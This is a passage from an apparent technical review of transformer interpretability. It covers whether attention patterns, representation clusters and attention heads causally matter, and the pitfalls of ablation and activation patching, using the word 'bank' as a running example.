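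Gupta and colleagues conclude that concentrated attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. The claim that it isn't sufficient is well supported, but the claim that it's necessary isn't. In the second dataset, the third head's lowest reported entropy was 0.63, so its attention was always fairly broad. Yet removing it from layer 17 changed the predictions by 0.035 standard deviations, almost half the largest effect of any head. The study covers only two artificial datasets. Also, a head that has no effect when removed alone might still matter if another head can compensate for its loss.

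*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found a similar mismatch between attention and patching effects at individual positions in a transformer trained on a number-theory task. Position 31 had the largest patching effect but received less than 1% of the attention in the head examined. Position 11 was among the two most attended positions overall but not among the ten with the largest effects. Attention did correctly indicate that prime-numbered positions were important as a group.

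### Forcing a model to attend elsewhere

Dangal and Shakya tested how changing attention affects predictions. They added a constant to the pre-softmax attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers. The largest constant, 2, raised average attention to these tokens by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

The extra attention brought little benefit. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got 0.3 points worse at 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and doesn't drive it.

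The paper notes two important weaknesses. The results for each LLaMA model come from only two random seeds, so the evidence of harm to the larger one is preliminary. The paper also confirms the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, attention sinks could have absorbed the added attention, in which case the lack of benefit there would be little evidence that added attention doesn't help.

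The shift is also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, so we would expect a rise much larger than 16 to 24% unless function words already received about 80% of the attention in the heads that dominate the average.

A more basic problem is that training has already adjusted the attention weights to make good predictions, so forcing every head to attend more to function words should not help much, even if attention is essential to the model. The experiment shows only that attending more to function words doesn't help, not that attention patterns have no effect. Blocking attention to those words would test their effect more directly.

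In another of their experiments, which is easier to interpret, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries damaged GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words elsewhere. At a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the correct word fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with random words. Dangal and Shakya suggest that function words help through the information their hidden states collect, not through how much attention they receive. Part of the difference may come from position, because the random words went in different places from the commas.

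They also argue that a model's loss of attention over distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts. In their clearest comparison, attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B and 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B between distances of 5 and 80 tokens. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the correct name above three distractors in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. The model that lost less attention did better, which seems to count against their claim, although two models can't establish a relationship.

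### Where attention patterns have been useful

An attention map shows which positions a head can read from. If the weight on a position is 0.001 and the value vector there has a typical length, the head takes almost nothing directly from that position. The information may still arrive through another head or another token.

Attention patterns also suggest hypotheses, and interventions have confirmed some of them. The best-known example is the induction head, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In a text that mentions "Anna Petrov" and later "Anna", an induction head at the second "Anna" attends to "Petrov", the token that followed the first "Anna", and makes it more likely as the next token.

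*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested whether induction heads depend on their characteristic attention pattern. Blocking just that pattern in 1% of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B reduced performance about as much as removing those heads. In InternLM2-20B, the two effects were within 4.1% of each other, though the gap widened at 3% of the heads. Blocking the pattern gives stronger evidence than removing a whole head because it changes only the attention that is supposed to explain the behaviour.

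Retrieval heads are another example. When a model copies a word from earlier in a long text, these heads attend to the earlier occurrence. According to *DySCO* (2026), they typically make up less than 5% of all heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that they affect tasks requiring precise recall more than other heads do. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) used inputs of about 8,000 tokens to identify such heads in models that process both text and images. Blocking them on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens reduced accuracy to zero at finding an image and to 9.1% at finding a piece of text. How much such results prove depends on the controls, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends comparing any effect with the effect of removing similar heads.

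Attention patterns can predict behaviour without explaining it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. A model could solve the task by checking either that there were equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that they were properly nested, because the two rules always gave the same answer in the training data. The rules give different answers for "))((", which has equal numbers of each but is not properly nested.

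In some models, certain heads distinguished positions where a closing parenthesis had come too early from those where none had. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so the researchers could predict a model's behaviour from its attention on familiar data. But removing the heads showed that some had made models less likely to follow the rule. In a second set of 79 models, which turned statements into questions, a similar pattern predicted which rule a model followed, but removing the heads did not change its behaviour on new sentences.

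Li and colleagues compare this to a genetic study that links red hair with tolerance of painkillers. A correlation can be useful for prediction whether or not it is causal. But these results are a reason for caution about claims of how a model works, because the attention pattern looked exactly as it would if the heads implemented the rule.

### Features spread over several heads

Interpreting heads one at a time may also be a mistake. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of attention superposition, in which a model spreads one pattern of information movement over several heads. They trained an auxiliary network to reproduce the work of a layer in an 18-layer transformer. The network used 100,000 features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads in its own proportions.

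When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also more often connected words that seemed unrelated. In another experiment, a sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for the two layers, which suggests that features extend across layers.

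The entropy of individual heads can be a poor guide to how selectively the model moves a particular piece of information. Suppose that at "bank", one head divides its attention equally between "They" and "fished", and another divides its attention equally between "fished" and "from". Neither head singles out "fished", but a feature that uses both heads equally gives it a weight of 0.5 and the other two words 0.25 each. The entropy of these combined weights is 1.5 bits, higher than the 1 bit of either head, even though they favour one word and each head's weights do not.

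Jermyn and colleagues also grouped the features by which heads each feature used. Some groups made sense, such as one for features that track a word's position within a sentence. But with k-means, the cluster sizes varied smoothly from small to large whatever the number of clusters, so they showed no sign of a few separate families of features.

They call these results preliminary and consider them moderate evidence for superposition across heads. The auxiliary network takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can help show what information moves and where, but not why a head attends to one word rather than another. They regard explaining this as the main unsolved problem.

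### Which claims need an intervention

For the head that gives 73% of its weight to "fished", the evidence needed depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| At "bank", the head gives "fished" more weight than any other word | The attention map |
| The head copies more from the position of "fished" than from any other | The map and the lengths of the value vectors |
| What it copies comes from the word "fished" | A method that traces mixing through earlier layers, or a comparison with other verbs in the same position |
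| The head attends to whichever word settles the meaning of "bank" | Attention maps for many sentences, with the deciding word in different positions |
| The model's next-word prediction depends on this attention | An intervention that blocks or replaces these weights |
| The model uses what the head copies to distinguish the two senses | An intervention that replaces the copied information with that from a "borrowed" sentence |

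## Testing whether the model uses its clusters

As with attention weights, only an intervention can show that a model uses its clusters. If later layers rely on a grouping, moving a hidden state from one cluster's centre towards another's should change the output as expected from the concept, and by more than other moves of the same size. Researchers can also erase the directions that separate the clusters and check whether the output stops depending on the concept.

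### Moving "bank" from one sense to the other

Suppose we collect several hundred sentences like "They fished from the bank" and "They borrowed from the bank", with many different verbs, and find that the hidden states at "bank" in some layer form one cluster for each sense. Let $c_{\text{river}}$ and $c_{\text{company}}$ be the averages of the two clusters. For a new river sentence with hidden state $h$, we compute

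$$h' = h + t\,(c_{\text{company}} - c_{\text{river}})$$

We then replace $h$ with $h'$ and run the remaining layers. Setting $t = 1$ shifts the activation by the full distance from one centre to the other. If the model uses this difference, "to" should become more likely than "of" as the next word.

Smaller values of $t$ help show whether the model uses clusters or just a direction. If later layers read a single direction, the log-odds of "to" against "of" should change roughly in proportion to $t$. If they treat the senses as two categories, the log-odds should hardly change while $h'$ is inside the river cluster, then change quickly as $h'$ crosses the gap.

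The choice of layer also matters. In the last few layers, the move is almost certain to work, for the same reason that patching is almost certain to work there. In an early layer, it can fail even if the model uses the distinction, because later layers can attend to "fished" again and restore the original sense. In the patching experiments by Scott and colleagues, hidden states from the middle to late layers of Llama-3.2-3B already had a substantial effect on the output. This is better evidence than their results for the final layers.

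A random vector of the same length is a weak control here, as it was when Yu and colleagues subtracted cluster averages. A better control would be to move $h$ the same distance in a direction along which the hidden states at "bank" do vary, such as from sentences that begin with "They" towards sentences that begin with "She".

Even when moving an activation from one cluster centre to another changes the model's output as expected, the test doesn't show which property of the cluster caused the change. *ICA Lens* (2026) followed four occurrences of "bank" in one paragraph through GPT-2 Small. In later layers, the riverside uses split into a mixture of components for water, location, posture, movement and outdoor space. Moving an activation between the centres changes all of these at once.

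The output also has to use the word in the right sense. In *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a model continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury". When the experimenters steered it towards "bank" with the input embedding of "bank" minus that of "treasury", it wrote about a river bank and a rising flood. A vector they built another way produced "bank for safekeeping". The paper concludes that input embeddings don't carry the meaning precisely enough. Another possible reason is that subtracting "treasury" from "bank" removes the financial meaning the two words share.

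*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) reports a direct test of cluster centres, with one centre for each answer to a set of questions. For each model, the experimenters took 121 to 233 questions it had answered wrongly and moved the hidden states from the wrong answer's centre to the right answer's. They also moved the states towards the centre of a third answer, which, at 90% of the model's depth, produced that answer in 82 to 95% of cases. When the model had answered correctly, moving the states towards another answer's centre switched it to that answer in 68 to 89% of cases.

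The experimenters used random moves of the same length as a control. The third answers are more convincing than this control, because a move that merely disrupted the model would not produce one particular answer so reliably. However, only a tenth of the layers remained to process the moved states, and by that depth the centre for an answer may be little more than the centre for the words the model is about to write.

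Clusters don't always pass such tests. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined clusters of sparse-autoencoder features and found only one for which the results of passive prediction and steering agreed. That cluster distinguished grammatical persons, and steering between first and third person worked moderately well.

### Erasing a concept from a subspace

Erasing a concept is hard because a model may hold the same information in several places. Suppose a hidden state contains the sense of "bank" twice, as (1, 1) for rivers and (−1, −1) for companies. A probe could rely on the first number alone. If we deleted that number and the output stayed the same, we might conclude that the model doesn't use the sense, when it was using the second number.

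In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) propose four measures that can detect this problem. They first estimate a subspace for a concept, then train new classifiers on the part of each hidden state inside it and on the part outside it. Retention is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy outside it. Purity is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace, and interference is the error rate for that second concept outside it. A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference.

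The researchers tested this on short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions, using BERT's hidden state at the CLS token. They compared logistic regression, a standard kind of probe, with LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts. For a gender subspace, with profession as the second concept, the results in percent were:

| Measure | Logistic regression | LEACE | Random subspace | Ideal |
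|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 99.3 | 99.3 | 60.3 | 99.1 |
| Leakage | 98.7 | 58.6 | 99.1 | 53.5 |
| Purity | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference | 25.5 | 26.5 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

The ideal values come from the full hidden state or from always guessing the most common label, so real subspaces can slightly exceed them. Both methods found subspaces from which a classifier could read gender almost perfectly. But after the subspace found by logistic regression was removed, a new classifier could still read gender with 98.7% accuracy. Removing only that subspace would therefore reveal little about whether BERT uses gender.

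Purity in this framework measures how badly a classifier predicts a *different* concept from the subspace, whereas cluster purity measures how well clusters match the concept of interest. The random subspace has the highest possible purity even though it contains little information about gender, because one dimension isn't enough to distinguish 28 professions.

The subspace can also depend on the examples used to find it. In HuBERT, a speech transformer, the researchers estimated speaker subspaces and tested them on 40 other speakers. A 40-dimensional subspace estimated from 1,172 speakers gave 60.9% retention and 39.7% leakage. Using 500 dimensions raised retention to 77.4% and reduced leakage to 6.9%, but purity fell from 89.0% to 30.2% because the larger subspace also contained much of the information about speech sounds.

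All four measures rely on probes, so they don't test whether the model uses its clusters. One could test this by erasing a subspace with low leakage and low interference, letting the model continue from the altered hidden state, and checking whether its own output changes.

### Hierarchies that a model does use

The clearest recent example of a model both grouping concepts and using the grouping involves hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studied these hierarchies in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each level of a hierarchy, it used a linear map to approximate how the model computes a category, such as "Japan", from a member, such as "Osaka". Inverting the map gave a direction $v_c$ for each category $c$.

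They measured accuracy by assigning each new member to the category whose direction had the largest dot product with its hidden state. To test use, they replaced the original category $c$ with another one, $c'$, at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{c'} - v_c)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. For "Paris is part of", the intervention subtracts the direction for France and adds the one for Germany. It counts as a success if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". For comparison, the researchers repeated both tests with the average hidden state of each category's members, which is the centre of a cluster defined by the labels. These are the shares of successes in Llama 3.1 8B:

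| Domain | Accuracy, linear map | Intervention, linear map | Accuracy, averages | Intervention, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The directions from the linear map also formed clusters, such as one for Africa and one for Asia. So the information is present, and changing the directions often, but not always, changes the prediction. The interventions made the model predict soccer for the baseball player Hank Aaron, but it still predicted basketball for LeBron James when the target was tennis.

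Moving hidden states between cluster averages mostly failed where moving them along the learned directions succeeded. A failed move between averages is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a concept. The size of the moves may explain part of the difference, unless both methods moved the hidden states equally far.

Accuracy also did not reliably indicate whether a model used its clusters. When the researchers learned a map in one domain and applied it in another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but interventions succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. On a set of examples shared by all four models, Qwen3 14B had an accuracy of 0.80 for organisms, but only 12% of interventions worked.

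### Heads that encode a concept and heads that drive the answer

In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found a similar mismatch between attention heads. They gave Llama 3.1 models lists of word pairs that illustrated a concept, such as antonyms or the category an object belongs to. Each concept appeared in three formats: English, another language and multiple choice.

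The researchers ranked the heads in two ways. The first was activation patching. They scrambled the word pairs so that the pairs no longer illustrated the concept, inserted one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The second measured how consistently a head represents the concept. They calculated the similarity between the head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then how well these similarities matched a table with a 1 for pairs that share a concept and a 0 for pairs that don't.

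Many heads with high consistency scores had low causal effects. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the summed outputs of the 100 most causally important heads grouped prompts largely by format, with all the multiple-choice prompts together whatever their concept. The summed outputs of the three most consistent heads grouped prompts by concept. The choice of prompts doesn't seem to explain this, because 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same when the researchers repeated the patching with antonyms in all three formats.

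The researchers conclude that abstract information about the concept plays only a small part in predicting the next word. That may be too strong, because patching one head at a time can miss information that several heads carry together. Their steering experiment shows that the concept can have an effect. When a prompt mixed antonyms with French translations, adding the sum for the three consistent heads made antonyms more likely, although the researchers had to multiply the sum by ten. When the prompt contained no examples, adding the sum produced the right answer only 14% of the time in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one, compared with 50% and 58% for the causally important heads.

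A follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), extends the result to more models. The two sets of heads appear in similar layers but are largely distinct.

### Where fine-tuning changes attention

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether layers whose attention changes a lot when a model learns a task are also important for that task. They fine-tuned four models on sentiment, question answering and translation, and measured how far each layer's attention weights had moved from the original model's. They then used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the answer, and added up the scores of the top 400 connections in each layer.

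The layers where attention changed most were often not the most important ones. The researchers measured how widely each quantity was spread over the layers using a normalised entropy, which is 1 if all layers have equal shares. This entropy describes layers, not the attention of a token. For causal importance it was 0.40 to 0.74, which in a 16-layer model corresponds to an effective number of about 3 to 8 layers. It was consistently higher for attention change.

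This comparison is somewhat uneven, because attention change includes every head, while causal importance includes only the top 400 connections. Leaving out the rest tends to make importance look more concentrated. The researchers checked the gradient estimates with real patching. Corrupting the top 400 connections reduced performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random ones. The top connections matter more, but random sets would include few of them, so the large effect of corrupting random connections suggests that importance is less concentrated than the entropies indicate.

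### Heads that focus on the same texts

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, clustered heads and then used ablation to decide which clusters mattered. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight at one position, a simple measure of how concentrated its attention was. A head counted as focused on a text if this weight was above the head's own median. Xu estimated how strongly each pair of heads tended to focus on the same texts, used these estimates to group the heads, and set the outputs of one group to zero. As controls, Xu used five random sets with the same number of heads.

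In OLMo 1B, removing a group of ten heads on natural text raised the loss from 6.03 to 7.47 and cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. Removing random sets of heads slightly lowered the loss. This is good evidence that the group matters. It doesn't show that the heads work together, since ten individually important heads would give the same result.

The evidence is weaker in Pythia 1B, where removing nine heads raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu emphasizes that the score (logit) of the correct token fell by 3.00, and suggests that later layers partly compensated for the missing heads. But the loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the scores, minus the correct token's score, so that logarithm must have fallen by about 2.95. The scores of other tokens must therefore have fallen by a similar amount, and lowering every score equally doesn't change the prediction. The fall in accuracy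 from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads matter.

Xu also clustered attention heads in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Clustering found no useful groups until Xu sorted the texts by the networks they activated. In one set of texts, the groups of heads then agreed with known head types at an adjusted Rand index of 0.19, compared with an average of 0.085 across ten random sortings, none of which scored as high. Yet removing one of these groups, containing 22 heads, improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.65 on those texts and by 1.25 on the others.

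Xu also followed heads through training and found that concentrated attention and function could appear separately. Some heads became important before they formed their pattern of attending to the first token. At one checkpoint, heads that attend to the previous token had a sharp pattern but no measurable function.

### Ablating the wrong thing

Interventions can also mislead. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, from October 2026, describes an error in existing code that was meant to switch off one head in GPT-2 Small. Each head produces 64 numbers, and the layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768. A matrix mixes these numbers before the layer adds the result to the hidden state. The code set 64 numbers to zero after this mixing, so it removed a small part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

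On a task that required repeating a four-word sequence, the effects measured with the faulty method correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones. The two methods shared none of their top five heads.

The paper also recommends measuring the log-probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the repetition task right, so removing a head could make it much less confident without changing many answers. On simple addition it got 0%, so accuracy couldn't fall. One of Xu's other tests has this problem, because OLMo 1B was right only 1% of the time before Xu removed any heads.

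Using the correct method, the experimenters chose the five most important heads on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. But a comparison with addition gave only weak evidence that the heads were specific to repetition ($p = 0.078$), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger run ($p = 0.274$). The equivalent check for "bank" is whether an intervention that swaps its two senses leaves unrelated predictions unchanged.

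### Apparent backups and the size of an ablation

When researchers ablate one component, they often find that others seem to compensate for it, so ablation can underestimate how important the component was. The usual interpretation is that models contain backups that switch on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many of these components are already active before the ablation.

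They asked four language models to judge pairs of statements that were identical except for one fact, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

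A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. If the activations are 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which goes past the value for the opposite answer instead of just removing the information. If the activations are 5 and 4, the same ablation is a dose of −9. Setting a neuron to zero for every text therefore applies very different doses to different texts.

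Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. Within the natural range from −1 to 1, the contribution of 68 of them changed roughly linearly. For 52 of the 68, it rose as the main neurons' signal weakened. Many of these components count against the verdict in the intact model, and removing the signal also removes that effect. For example, if a neuron adds 5 to the correct answer's score and causes a later component to subtract 1, ablating the neuron lowers the score by only 4, even though no backup component has become active.

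The lines also predicted the effects of doses that the researchers hadn't used to fit them, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This supports a steady response rather than a sudden switch. But the main evidence comes from one true-or-false task and from components that the researchers selected because they promote or suppress words related to truth. It doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere. Anyone moving "bank" between clusters should report results for several values of $t$ and keep most of them between 0 and 1.

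### Unnatural activations and unintended routes

A moved hidden state may be unlike any that the model normally produces. If the river and company clusters are stretched in different directions, adding the difference between their centres to a hidden state can put it outside both. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often create such activations. They consider this harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but not if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. They propose training interventions to stay closer to natural activations, which makes harmful effects less likely.

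Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how an inactive pathway can make an intervention look successful. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is −1 for rivers and 1 for companies, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0, though later layers would predict "to" if it were 1. Now patch only the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a company sentence into a river sentence:

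$$(-1,0) + \big(v\cdot(1,0) - v\cdot(-1,0)\big)\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The model now predicts "to", although the first coordinate has no effect on the output and the second never differs between the two senses of "bank". The patch has combined them into a variable that the model doesn't use, so the changed prediction doesn't show that the direction encodes the word's sense.

The researchers found a real example in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching one direction inside the feed-forward network of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although patching the network's entire activation didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction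 that the network's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

Patching a direction in the hidden state after the same layer worked much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7% on average, which reversed it, and flipped 74.8% of predictions. With the ignored part removed, the reduction was still 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider it safer to patch directions in the hidden state that passes between layers than directions inside a feed-forward network.
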